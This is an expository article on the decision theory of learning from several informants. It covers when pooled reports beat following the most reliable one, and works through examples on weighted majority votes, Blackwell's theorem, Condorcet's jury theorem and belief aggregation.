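# Learning from several informants: when combining their reports beats following the best one

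## The observer, the informants and what counts as beating the best

Learning from several informants is a problem in decision theory and in the economics of social learning, the field that studies how people update their beliefs by watching others or talking to them. An observer wants to know some fact that she cannot check. Several informants each have their own evidence about it, and she hears what they believe or sees what they do. If she knows which informant is the most reliable, she can follow that one. The question is when she can do better by also using the other reports, and by how much.

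Suppose three doctors separately examine a patient for a disease that half of people with her symptoms have. The first doctor diagnoses such cases correctly 90 percent of the time, the second 70 percent and the third 60 percent, whether or not the patient is ill. The first doctor says she has the disease, and the other two say she does not. She could side with the majority, side with the best doctor, or weigh all three opinions.

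Economists describe situations like hers with a small model. The unknown fact is the *state*, here ill or well. The *prior* is the probability that everyone gives to each state before seeing any evidence. Each *informant* then receives a *private signal*, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees and whose distribution depends on the state. In the base case of *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), the two states are equally likely, and each signal points to one of them, with the same probability *p* > 1/2 of pointing to the true one. The signals are also *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the state, one informant's signal carries no information about another's. (Doctors who all relied on the same faulty blood test would violate this.) An informant's *private belief* is the probability that she gives to each state based on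 her private signal alone.

The *observer* usually has no access to the informants' private signals. She may get a *belief report*, which is the informant's probability, or only an *action report*, which is the informant's choice, such as whether a doctor prescribed a drug. Some actions reveal more than others. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) mentions a trader whose bid might reveal the value she puts on an asset, or only whether she thinks it overpriced or underpriced. The observer can also have a private signal of her own, like a physician who asks colleagues for a second opinion, or she can have only the reports, like a patient.

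### Odds and log-likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event with probability *P* are *P*/(1 − *P*), and the rule becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015) is a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that was published only after it was declassified. It includes a medical example with invented figures. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The man in the example died in his bed, as do 2/3 of men who die of heart failure and 1/4 of other men, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. His father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6, a factor of 12/5), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against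 1/20, a factor of 10). Together the three factors multiply the odds by 64, so the posterior odds that he died of heart failure are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent.

Turing noted that the likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. He also took logarithms, so that the ratios could be added instead of multiplied. The logarithm of each ratio, the *log-likelihood ratio*, is positive for evidence in favour of the theory, negative for evidence against it and zero for worthless evidence. In Turing's units, decibans, the three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10, the prior odds count for −6, and the total is 12.1. Similarly, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that an observer's final log-odds are the log-odds she has drawn from other people's behaviour plus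 the log-likelihood ratio of her own private signal.

The first doctor's diagnosis multiplies the patient's odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the other two opinions multiply them by 3/7 and 2/3. If she starts from even odds, they become 18 to 7, a probability of 72 percent. She should therefore side with the best doctor against the majority, but with less confidence than if she had heard only the first doctor, when the probability would be 90 percent.

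### When one informant is better than another

The three doctors are easy to rank because a single number describes each of them. In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) calculates what such a number is worth. With even prior odds and a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, a person expects 1/2 without information and *q* with a two-valued signal of accuracy *q*, so the signal is worth *q* − 1/2.

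Real informants are seldom so symmetrical. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2 percent of the women who had cancer and 33.6 percent of those who did not. We need both rates to judge how informative a reading is. *Bayes at the Bedside* gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so a recall by a radiologist with these average rates multiplies the odds of cancer by about 2.3. A decision not to recall multiplies them by about 0.36. A single accuracy figure hides this difference and also depends on the prior. Where one woman in a hundred has cancer, a radiologist who never recalled anybody would be right 99 percent of the time but would give no information about which women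 had it.

David Blackwell proposed a stricter comparison in the early 1950s. One source is *more informative* than another if a person who uses it can expect at least as high a payoff in every decision problem and under every prior. This looks impossible to check, but there is an equivalent condition that makes no mention of decisions. A signal is a *garbling* of another if one could manufacture it by taking the other signal's outcome and scrambling it at random, with no further knowledge of the state. In symbols,

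Pr(*z* | state) = Σ *g*(*z* | *y*) Pr(*y* | state), summing over *y*,

where *y* is the original outcome, *z* the noisier one, and the scrambling rule *g* is the same in every state. Reverse the 90 percent doctor's diagnosis at random one time in four and the result is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The 70 percent doctor's signal is therefore a garbling of the 90 percent doctor's. Any two symmetric two-valued signals rank by accuracy in this way.

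Blackwell's theorem states that the two definitions coincide. One direction is simple, because if scrambling signal *P* can produce signal *Q*, a holder of *P* can do the scrambling herself and then act as a holder of *Q* would. Liang proves the other direction geometrically. If no scrambling of *P* reproduces *Q*, then a holder of *Q* can achieve some pattern of behaviour, meaning a probability for each action in each state, that a holder of *P* cannot. The patterns that a holder of *P* can achieve form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates the unachievable pattern from all of them. Using the hyperplane's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which a holder of *Q* earns more than a holder of *P*.

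Many pairs of sources can't be ranked the same way across every decision problem. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) gives an example with two symptoms. Coughing occurs in 90 percent of Covid patients and 50 percent of flu patients, and fever in 50 percent of Covid patients and 90 percent of flu patients. If the diseases are equally common, either symptom alone identifies the disease 70 percent of the time. Suppose a drug is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Treating the patients who cough yields 8.5 on average, while treating the patients without fever yields 6.5. For a flu drug with the payoffs reversed, fever is the better guide by the same margin, so which symptom is the better informant depends on the treatment.

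Even where one informant ranks above another, the lower-ranked one may still add information. Liang points out that the definition of a garbling concerns each signal's distribution separately, not how the two signals occur together. The 70 percent doctor may have overheard the 90 percent doctor and got the diagnosis backwards one time in four, in which case her report adds nothing. Or she may have examined the patient herself, in which case it adds something new. Someone who studied each doctor's record separately could not tell these cases apart.

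### The floor

The *best informant* is the one with the highest expected accuracy, or more generally the highest expected payoff, before any report comes in. An observer who knows who that is can copy her. It follows that the best use of all the reports together can never be worse than the best informant alone:

value of all the reports ≥ the largest of the values of the single reports.

This is the *imitation principle*, also known as the improvement principle. Bikhchandani and colleagues state it for people who act repeatedly: a person can always choose today what her neighbour chose yesterday, so her expected payoff today is at least as high as her neighbour's was yesterday. She can usually do better than copy. Sadler explains in *Social Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that the principle is useful as a lower bound on the performance of a rational agent, who has to do at least as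 well as any simple rule available to her. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) uses the same reasoning when it argues that a person who gets one more observation can always ignore it. The bound also holds however the informants are correlated because, as De Oliveira and colleagues note, correlation doesn't change the expected payoff of an observer who follows one source and ignores the rest. An observer with a private signal could also ignore everybody and use her own evidence.

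The argument assumes that the observer knows which informant is best. A patient who knows that one of her three doctors is right 90 percent of the time, but not which one, cannot count on matching that accuracy. If she follows a doctor chosen at random, she will be right about 73 percent of the time.

It also assumes that the two of them want the same thing. In Sadler's version of the model, each agent has a threshold *t* between 0 and 1 that reflects how she weighs the two kinds of mistake, and she acts when her probability for the state exceeds *t*. An informant with a threshold of 1/5 will act on a probability of 30 percent, which an observer with a threshold of 4/5 would consider far too weak a reason to act. The observer can still learn from such an informant, but not by copying her without thinking. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that a vegetarian learns something different from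 another vegetarian's choice of restaurant than from a meat-lover's, and that the inference is straightforward as long as she knows which is which. An honest belief report removes most of the difficulty, because the observer can apply her own threshold to the informant's probability.

The bound does not settle whether the observer can do strictly better than the best informant. That depends on whether the other reports can ever give her good reason to overrule that informant.

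### Better than whom?

The claim that a group outperforms its members can mean that it beats the average member or that it beats the best one. Suppose that the three doctors make their mistakes independently. The average doctor is right 73 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the three is right 83 percent of the time. The vote is more accurate than the average doctor but less accurate than the best one, so a patient who knows her doctors' records would do better to follow the best one. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* found that pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of individual physicians in general, which does not settle how they would compare with those of the best physician in each group. Wolf and colleagues compared their groups of radiologists with both the average radiologist and the best one in the group. The standard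 set by the best one rises with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include an outstanding radiologist.

The fair benchmark for an observer who has to decide now is the informant who is best in expectation, not whoever turns out to have been right. With these three doctors, the chance that at least one gives the correct diagnosis is 98.8 percent, but no observer can hope to match that figure, because it amounts to choosing the doctor after learning the answer. People are tempted to make this comparison when they look back at a crash or an epidemic and find the one forecaster who saw it coming, though among enough forecasters there will nearly always be one. When the "best" informant is picked on the same cases used for the comparison, that informant's record reflects luck as well as skill.

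### Better choices and better beliefs

The patient's second and third opinions also show that information can change a probability without changing the decision. If the first doctor diagnoses the disease, its probability is 72 percent when both of the others disagree and 97 percent when both agree. It stays above one half whatever they say. If the patient only has to guess right, she will follow the first doctor and be right 90 percent of the time, the same as if she had never seen the other two.

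Liang sets a similar case as an exercise, with two independent signals that are each right three times in four. After one signal, the observer's probability for a given state is either 3/4 or 1/4. After two, it is 9/10 or 1/10 if they agree, which happens 5/8 of the time, and 1/2 if they disagree. The second signal makes her beliefs more spread out and so more informative, but her guesses are still right 3/4 of the time. When the signals agree, she makes the same guess she would have made from one signal, and when they disagree, either guess has a 1/2 chance of being right.

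The second signal is valuable for a different decision. Suppose an operation has a payoff of 1 if the patient is ill and −4 if the patient is well, so it is worth doing only if the probability of illness is above 80 percent. One signal never raises the observer's probability that high. Two signals that both indicate illness do, so having the second signal raises her expected payoff from zero to about 0.16. Whether an extra informant helps can therefore depend on whether we score the observer's probabilities or her choices, and on which choices she faces.

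### Right eventually, and right by Tuesday

Much of the theory is about what happens as the amount of evidence or the number of people grows without limit. *Eventual correctness* means that the choice is right from some point on, or that the probability of a right choice tends to one. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this asymptotic learning and show that the two versions are equivalent in their model, where people act one after another and each sees all the earlier choices. Mossel and Tamuz use "asymptotic learning" for a sequence of ever larger networks in which the probability that everybody learns the state approaches one.

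*Finite-sample accuracy* is the probability of being right after a stated number of signals, reports or periods, and it can be poor for a very long time in a process that is eventually correct. An observer who sees independent signals that are each right 51 percent of the time will get to the truth in the end, by the law of large numbers. After 101 of them, going with the majority makes her right only about 58 percent of the time. (The *learning rate*, the exponent at which the probability of a mistake shrinks over time, describes how quickly such a gap closes.)

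Many results about the long run depend on how strong a single private signal can be. Signals are *bounded* if the private beliefs they produce stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, and *unbounded* if those beliefs can come arbitrarily close to both. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example of each, and because both signals take values *s* between 0 and 1, the examples show that boundedness depends on the beliefs and not on the signal's own range. If the density of *s* is 1/2 + *s* in one state and 3/2 − *s* in the other, then with even prior odds the private belief stays between 1/4 and 3/4, so the signal is bounded. If the densities are 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*, the private belief is *s* itself, so the signal is unbounded. A signal is neither if it can come close to proving one state but not the other. For applied work, they regard the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as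 largely a matter of convenience, since no data could distinguish a source whose near-conclusive signals are extremely rare from a source that has none.

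## Informants with independent signals

Suppose two informants have separate evidence about a state that began at even odds, and each reports a probability of 70 percent. The observer should end up more confident than either of them. Each report amounts to a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If the two signals are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply, and her odds become 49 to 9, a probability of about 84.5 percent. (Averaging the two reports would leave her at 70 percent, as if both informants had looked at the same evidence.)

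In logarithms the ratios add. Write L for the log-odds of a probability *P*, that is, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). Then

L(observer) = L(prior) + Σ [L(report *i*) − L(prior)], summing over the informants.

Each bracket is one informant's log-likelihood ratio. The formula subtracts the prior inside the bracket because every informant has already counted it, and the observer should count it only once. With an even prior, L(prior) is zero and the reports add up. With other priors, the result can look odd. Suppose a disease affects one patient in five, and two doctors with independent evidence each put the probability at 50 percent. Each must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to move from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds. Together they move the odds to 4 to 1, so the observer should put the probability at 80 percent, even though neither doctor puts it above 50 percent.

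All of this needs conditional independence, which fails, for instance, when the informants have watched one another.

### The optimal weighted vote

Now suppose that each informant gives only a verdict, based on a symmetric two-valued signal, and that informant *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ in either state. The prior is even, the observer has no signal of her own, and she wants only to choose correctly. A verdict for a state multiplies the odds of that state by *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), so it adds

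*w*ᵢ = ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ))

to the log-odds, and a verdict against the state subtracts the same amount. The observer adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side. That is a weighted majority vote, and no other use of the verdicts is more accurate, because for every possible pattern of verdicts it picks the more probable state.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
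| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 2.20 |

An informant who is right 90 percent of the time has more than five times the weight of one who is right 60 percent of the time. At 50 percent the weight is zero. Below that it is negative, so the observer should count the informant's verdict for the opposite side. An informant who was always wrong would therefore be as useful as one who was always right.

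Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, prove a more general version that allows for an uneven prior and unequal stakes. Code a verdict for the first state as *x*ᵢ = 1 and a verdict for the second as *x*ᵢ = −1. Let α be the prior probability of the first state, and let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be what the observer gains in each state by choosing correctly instead of wrongly. She should choose the first state when

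Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln(*B*₁/*B*₂) > 0.

The proof considers each pattern of verdicts separately, which is possible because her expected payoff is a sum over all the patterns she might see. The first state is the better choice if α*B*₁ times the probability of the pattern in that state exceeds (1 − α)*B*₂ times its probability in the second. Because the signals are independent, both probabilities are products of the individual *p*ᵢ and 1 − *p*ᵢ, and taking logarithms turns the comparison into the sum above.

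The two extra terms can outweigh the informants' reports. For example, the three doctors from the previous section, with accuracies of 90, 70 and 60 percent, might be testing for a disease that only one patient in a hundred has. Their weights add up to 3.45, while the prior contributes −4.60. Even if all three diagnose the disease from their own examinations, its probability is only 24 percent. If a patient considers missing the disease and treating a healthy person equally bad, the diagnoses can't change her best decision, which is to decline treatment. If missing the disease is 99 times as bad, the stakes exactly cancel the prior, and her best decision is to follow the plain weighted vote.

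Several people found the weighting rule independently. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit a 1979 proof to Shapley and add that they later learned of the same mathematics in 1960s work on pattern recognition and automata. They find it counterintuitive that an informant's weight depends only on her own accuracy, not on how many others there are or how accurate they are. The observer can therefore keep the same weights when the panel changes. However, how often an informant changes the outcome depends heavily on the other informants.

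### When the others can overrule the best informant

Number the informants so that the first is the most accurate, and assume that all of them are right more than half the time. The observer chooses more accurately than the best informant exactly when

*w*₂ + *w*₃ + … + *w*ₙ > *w*₁.

To see why, suppose first that the inequality fails. Then the other informants' combined weight is no greater than the best informant's, so the weighted vote never gives the observer a reason to depart from the best informant's verdict, and the observer is right exactly as often as that informant. (If the two sides weigh the same, the states are equally probable and either choice does equally well.) Now suppose that the inequality holds. When all the others oppose the best informant, the state they favour is more probable, so the observer does better by siding with them. This happens with positive probability,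 since every informant is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For every other pattern of verdicts, the observer does at least as well as the best informant, so overall she is right strictly more often. Nitzan and Paroush state the condition as a corollary of their theorem.

With three informants we can also write down the size of the gain. Siding with the other two when they both disagree with the best one changes the observer's accuracy by

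(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂*p*₃ − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

The first term is the probability that the pair corrects a mistake, and the second is the probability that it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A simple majority of three adopts the pair's answer whether or not doing so improves accuracy.

| Accuracies | Best informant's weight | Others' total weight | Simple majority | Optimal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
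| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.741 | 0.741 |

Letting two informants who are each right 60 percent of the time outvote one who is right 90 percent of the time lowers the observer's accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points, compared with following the best informant alone. If the best informant is right only 70 percent of the time, the loss is under half a point, because when the other two both disagree with the best informant, either side is about equally likely to be right. The pair would begin to help if each were right 60.5 percent of the time, and at 65 percent they would raise the observer's accuracy by about 4 points.

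Shapley and Grofman give a similar pair of examples. When three informants have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the observer should always follow the best one. If the weakest informant's accuracy rises to 0.65, the observer should use simple majority instead. The informants' weights change smoothly, but the best rule has to jump at some point because three people can form a winning side in only a few ways. The observer's accuracy changes gradually. It starts to rise above 0.700 when the weakest informant's accuracy passes about 0.61, and reaches 0.719 when that informant's accuracy is 0.65.

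With only two informants, the condition can never hold, because the second cannot outweigh the first. A third can break their ties. If two doctors are each right 90 percent of the time, adding one who is right 60 percent of the time raises the observer's accuracy from 90 to 91.8 percent. The same doctor would add nothing to a panel of one doctor at 90 percent and one at 60 percent. Shapley and Grofman extend the idea to five informants, two at 90 percent and three at 60 percent. The best informant alone is right 90 percent of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time. The optimal vote is right 92.7 percent of the time. It follows the two strong informants when they agree and lets the other three decide when they don't.

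The condition determines whether there is a gain but not its size, which can be tiny. The observer needs six agreeing informants at 60 percent to outweigh one at 90 percent, because six have combined odds of 1.5⁶, or 11.4, against the best informant's 9, while five reach only 1.5⁵, or 7.6. All six will be right together less than 5 percent of the time. With these seven informants, the observer gains by overruling the best one when the other six all oppose her, but the observer's accuracy rises only from 0.900 to 0.901.

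### How often there is a gain

Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, calculates how often the best informant outweighs all the others combined when the weights are drawn at random from an exponential distribution, so that weak informants are common and strong ones rare. By symmetry, any given informant outweighs a second one with probability 1/2. If she does, her surplus has the same distribution as her original weight, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. That surplus then has a 1/2 chance of outweighing the third informant, and so on, so she outweighs all the others combined with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of informants. Any of the *n* informants might be the one who does this, so the probability that the observer should follow the best informant alone is *n*/2ⁿ⁻¹.

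Under the exponential distribution, following the best informant is the best rule in 75 percent of panels of three, 31 percent of panels of five and 3.5 percent of panels of nine. These figures depend somewhat on the distribution. With five informants whose accuracies are spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the figure is about 20 percent. Simple majority is the best rule far less often, in 1 percent of panels of five under the exponential distribution and 2 percent under the even spread. So with three randomly drawn informants, combining reports usually gains nothing over following the best one. With nine it nearly always helps, but an equal vote is seldom the best way to combine them.

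A small panel has few options between following one informant and giving everyone an equal vote. For five informants, Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008), in *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules*, list only seven weighted votes that are really different. One of them gives the best informant three votes and everyone else one, so she loses only if all four others oppose her. Even three votes may be too few. If the informants' accuracies are 0.95, 0.72, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.61, the observer should follow the first informant even if all the others disagree.

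An observer who can rank the informants but doesn't know their accuracies might decide to take a simple majority of the top few. It would be convenient if accuracy rose up to some ideal number and then fell, but Berend and colleagues prove that it need not. For panels made up of the best one, the best three, the best five and so on, every ordering of their accuracies is possible for some set of informants. Take one informant at 70 percent and four at 60 percent. The best one alone is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three 69.6 percent and a majority of all five 71.7 percent. Someone who tried a panel of three and saw the accuracy fall would be wrong to conclude that a larger panel must be worse still. (With the optimal weights, the five reach 72.1 percent.)

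Adding up the probabilities of all the patterns of verdicts becomes laborious for large panels. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) bounds the error of the optimal vote using the committee potential, which is the sum of (*p*ᵢ − 1/2)*w*ᵢ over the informants. This is half the expected total log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. An informant who is right 90 percent of the time contributes 0.88 to the sum and one who is right 60 percent of the time contributes 0.04, so by this measure it takes about 22 informants at 60 percent to match one at 90 percent.

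### Unequal errors

The rule that two equally good informants give no gain over one depends on their mistakes being symmetric. Suppose an observer hears from two radiologists who have the average recall rates in the mammogram study and whose errors are conditionally independent. With even prior odds, following one of them makes the observer right 71.3 percent of the time. A decision not to recall lowers the odds of cancer by a larger factor than a recall raises them, so if the two radiologists disagree, cancer is slightly less likely than not. The observer should therefore conclude that a woman has cancer only if both radiologists recall her. This makes the observer right 73.4 percent of the time, about two points more than following one radiologist.

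When the signals are symmetric, the observer can quickly tell whether the others can overrule the best informant by comparing their weights. When the signals are asymmetric, each informant has one weight for a positive verdict and another for a negative one, so the observer has to check combinations of verdicts. The accuracy of the optimal rule is also harder to estimate. Kontorovich and Avital (2024) give upper and lower bounds on it in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, and knew of no earlier nontrivial estimate.

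### The observer's own evidence

If the observer has a signal of her own that is independent of the others, she adds it to the sum as one more informant's report. The combination then has to beat both the best informant and her own judgement alone.

A learner's own signal, even a very weak one, can make other people's reports useful. Suppose her informants are right 70, 60 and 60 percent of the time. If she has no evidence herself, she gains nothing from the two weaker informants. If she has a signal that is right 55 percent of the time, she is still the least accurate of the four, but her signal's weight of 0.20 brings the total against the best informant to 1.01, which exceeds his 0.85. She should therefore overrule him when both of the others and her own signal point the other way, which makes her right 70.9 percent of the time.

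If the best informant is right 90 percent of the time, the learner needs much better evidence to gain from combining reports. Suppose the other two informants are again right 60 percent of the time. Her own signal must then be right more than 80 percent of the time, because at exactly 80 percent her signal and the other two reports together give odds of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, the same as the best informant's report alone. At 85 percent she gains about one percentage point, and again only by overruling the best informant when her signal and both other informants disagree with that report.

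### Graded signals

An informant with a symmetric two-valued signal always has the same degree of confidence. The doctor, for example, is 90 percent sure in every case. Most real informants are less sure in some cases than in others, and if they report how sure they are, the observer can overrule them when they are unsure.

Suppose the best informant reports a belief that has a positive probability of falling within any given distance of the point where the observer would switch her choice, which is 1/2 for an even prior and equal stakes. Then any informative second report from an independent source gives her a strict gain, however weak the report is, and there is no need to compare total weights. The probabilities of the report's possible values add up to one in both states, so if one value is more common in the first state, another must be more common in the second. An informative report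 therefore sometimes favours one state and sometimes the other, and for some *c* > 0 it sometimes shifts the log-odds by at least *c* in each direction. When the first informant's log-odds are within *c* of zero and the second report shifts them the other way by at least *c*, the observer switches and is more likely to be right.

Signals with Gaussian noise show how large the gain can be. Suppose the state is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and informant *i* sees the state plus normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ. If she reports the sign of what she sees, she is right with probability Φ(1/σᵢ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. When σᵢ = 1, this probability is 0.841.

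A signal value *s* from informant *i* has a log-likelihood ratio of 2*s*/σᵢ². If the true state is +1, this has mean 2/σᵢ² and variance 4/σᵢ². Independent signals add, and so do their means and variances. Write *T* for the sum of 1/σᵢ² over all the informants. The observer's total log-likelihood ratio is then normal with mean 2*T* and variance 4*T*, and she is right when it is positive, which has probability

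Φ(2*T*/√(4*T*)) = Φ(√*T*).

A second informant with twice as much noise, σ = 2, would alone be right Φ(0.5) = 69.1 percent of the time. Adding this informant raises *T* from 1 to 1.25 and the observer's accuracy from 84.1 percent to Φ(√1.25) = 86.8 percent. If the signals were two-valued with the same accuracies, the second informant would not improve the observer's accuracy.

Most of that gain remains even if the second informant gives only a verdict. The observer should then follow her whenever the first informant's belief lies between about 31 and 69 percent, which happens about one time in five. With this rule, the observer is right 86.0 percent of the time. It matters more that the first informant reveals when she is in doubt than that the second does.

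In the Gaussian case, the quality and number of informants also trade off simply. Four informants with σ = 2 give *T* = 1, so together they are exactly as good as one with σ = 1.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about combining verdicts concerns simple majority. The Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785, and people usually cite it in support of the claim that groups judge better than individuals. Suppose that *n* voters, with *n* odd, each have the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right and are independent of one another. The majority is right with probability

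*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. The theorem states that *P*ₙ rises with *n* and approaches 1. For *p* = 0.6, it is 0.648 with three voters, 0.683 with five, 0.710 with seven and about 0.98 with 101. If *p* is below 1/2, everything goes into reverse and the majority becomes more and more certain to be wrong.

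The limit follows from the law of large numbers, since the share of correct votes settles down at *p*, which is more than half. The steady rise takes a little more work. Imagine adding two voters to an odd-numbered group. They can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote. If it was wrong by one vote, they rescue it when both are right, and if it was right by one vote, they spoil it when both are wrong. In a group of equals, being right by one vote is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as being wrong by one vote. The newcomers, with accuracies *q* and *r*, therefore help if

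*qr*/((1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)) > *p*/(1 − *p*),

or in other words, if their two weights add up to more than the weight of one existing member. Two more voters of the same accuracy always satisfy this.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, extend the argument to groups of unequal members. They prove that adding two people to a group that uses simple majority makes it more accurate if the newcomers' weights together exceed the weight of the best existing member. In their example, every existing member is right 70 percent of the time, and the newcomers are right 60 and 65 percent of the time. Adding them lowers the members' average accuracy but makes the majority more accurate, whatever the size of the group. Two newcomers at 60 percent would make the majority less accurate, also at any size. Additional informants can reduce accuracy only because simple majority gives them too much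 weight, and they can never do so under the optimal weights.

Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote of five people who are each right 60 percent of the time is more accurate than any one of them. But because these voters are equally good, beating the best one is the same as beating the average one, so the theorem doesn't apply to a group where one member stands out. The versions for unequal voters concern large groups. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises the result that, under independence and mild regularity conditions, the majority's accuracy still tends to 1 as the group grows, as long as the voters' average accuracy stays above one half. For a group of a given size, the guarantee is much weaker. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), the majority is typically more accurate than the average voter but only in some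 cases more accurate than the best.

A small group's majority vote can be less accurate than even its average member. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the example of one voter who is always right and two who are each right 28 percent of the time. Their average accuracy is 52 percent, but the majority is right only 48 percent of the time. An observer who knew which voter was best could be right every time by following that voter.

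If independent voters are each right more than half the time, a large enough group deciding by majority will beat any single fallible informant. But it takes about 40 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time to match one informant who is right 90 percent of the time. A committee or a panel of doctors will therefore often be too small to beat the expert.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the prediction that very large groups are almost certain to be right untenable, because voters share evidence and other influences that make them err together. Holding those common causes fixed can restore independence, for instance by looking only at trials in which a particular witness lied. But in such trials the voters may well be wrong more often than right, and adding more voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

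Suppose the shared evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten and misleading in the tenth. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time when the evidence is sound and 40 percent of the time when it is misleading, and the votes are independent within each kind of case. One voter is then right 58 percent of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 65 percent of the time. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 90 percent but never exceeds it, because the majority of a very large group is wrong in almost every misleading case. An informant who is right 95 percent of the time would be more accurate than the majority, however many such voters there were.

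## What belief reports and action reports leave out

An observer with only one informant needs to know only that informant's belief. Suppose she has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. If the informant puts the probability of illness at *P*, the expected payoff of each option is *P* times its payoff for an ill patient plus (1 − *P*) times its payoff for a well one. The evidence affects this calculation only through *P*, so if the informant's belief is 70 percent, the observer should make the same decision whether the informant saw a scan or a blood test.

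Several informants' beliefs about a question may not be enough to answer it, even when their combined information would be. Liang gives an example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, where the question is whether the state is in {1, 4}. One informant learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Whatever they learn, each is left with two possible states, one in {1, 4} and one outside it, so each reports a probability of 1/2. But if the state is 1, the first informant knows it is in {1, 2} and the second knows it is in {1, 3}. Only state 1 is in both sets, so together they could answer the question with certainty.

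The same thing can happen whenever the question is whether two things match. Suppose there are two equally common blood types, and one nurse knows the donor's type while another knows the patient's. Neither can tell whether the types match, but they could if they told each other what they knew. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use the example of two people who each flip a coin in private. Both put the probability of a match at 1/2, which the paper calls a false consensus. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, describe a similar problem with many people, in which each member of a group privately sees a random 0 or 1 and the question is whether the total is odd. Even someone who knew every number but one would still put the probability at 1/2.

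In these examples the best informant is right half the time and the pooled evidence is always right, so combining the evidence improves accuracy about as much as it could. An observer who hears only the beliefs gets none of that gain. Adding the log-likelihood ratios doesn't help, because both are zero. Adding them fails because the signals are not conditionally independent. If the blood types match, the donor's type determines the patient's.

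The observer could solve the problem by asking for beliefs about all four states. If the state is 1, the first informant would report probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the second would report 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0. The signals are conditionally independent given the full state, since the full state fixes them both. For such cases Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, gives the formula

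*q*(θ) ∝ π(θ) × Π [*q*ᵢ(θ)/π(θ)], multiplying over the informants,

where π(θ) is the prior probability of state θ, *q*ᵢ(θ) is informant *i*'s belief and *q*(θ) is the pooled belief. Here it gives state 1 a probability of one. The informants' beliefs about the match were useless only because they left out the facts that connected one informant's evidence to the other's.

### Talking until they agree

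The informants might do better if they heard each other's beliefs, revised their own and reported again. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must hold the same belief about an event if their beliefs about it are *common knowledge*, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

Liang's proof uses the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's possible pieces of information divide this set into parts. Her belief must be the same number, *q*₁, in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event within the whole set is an average over the parts, so it is also *q*₁. The same argument for the second person shows that this probability is *q*₂, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

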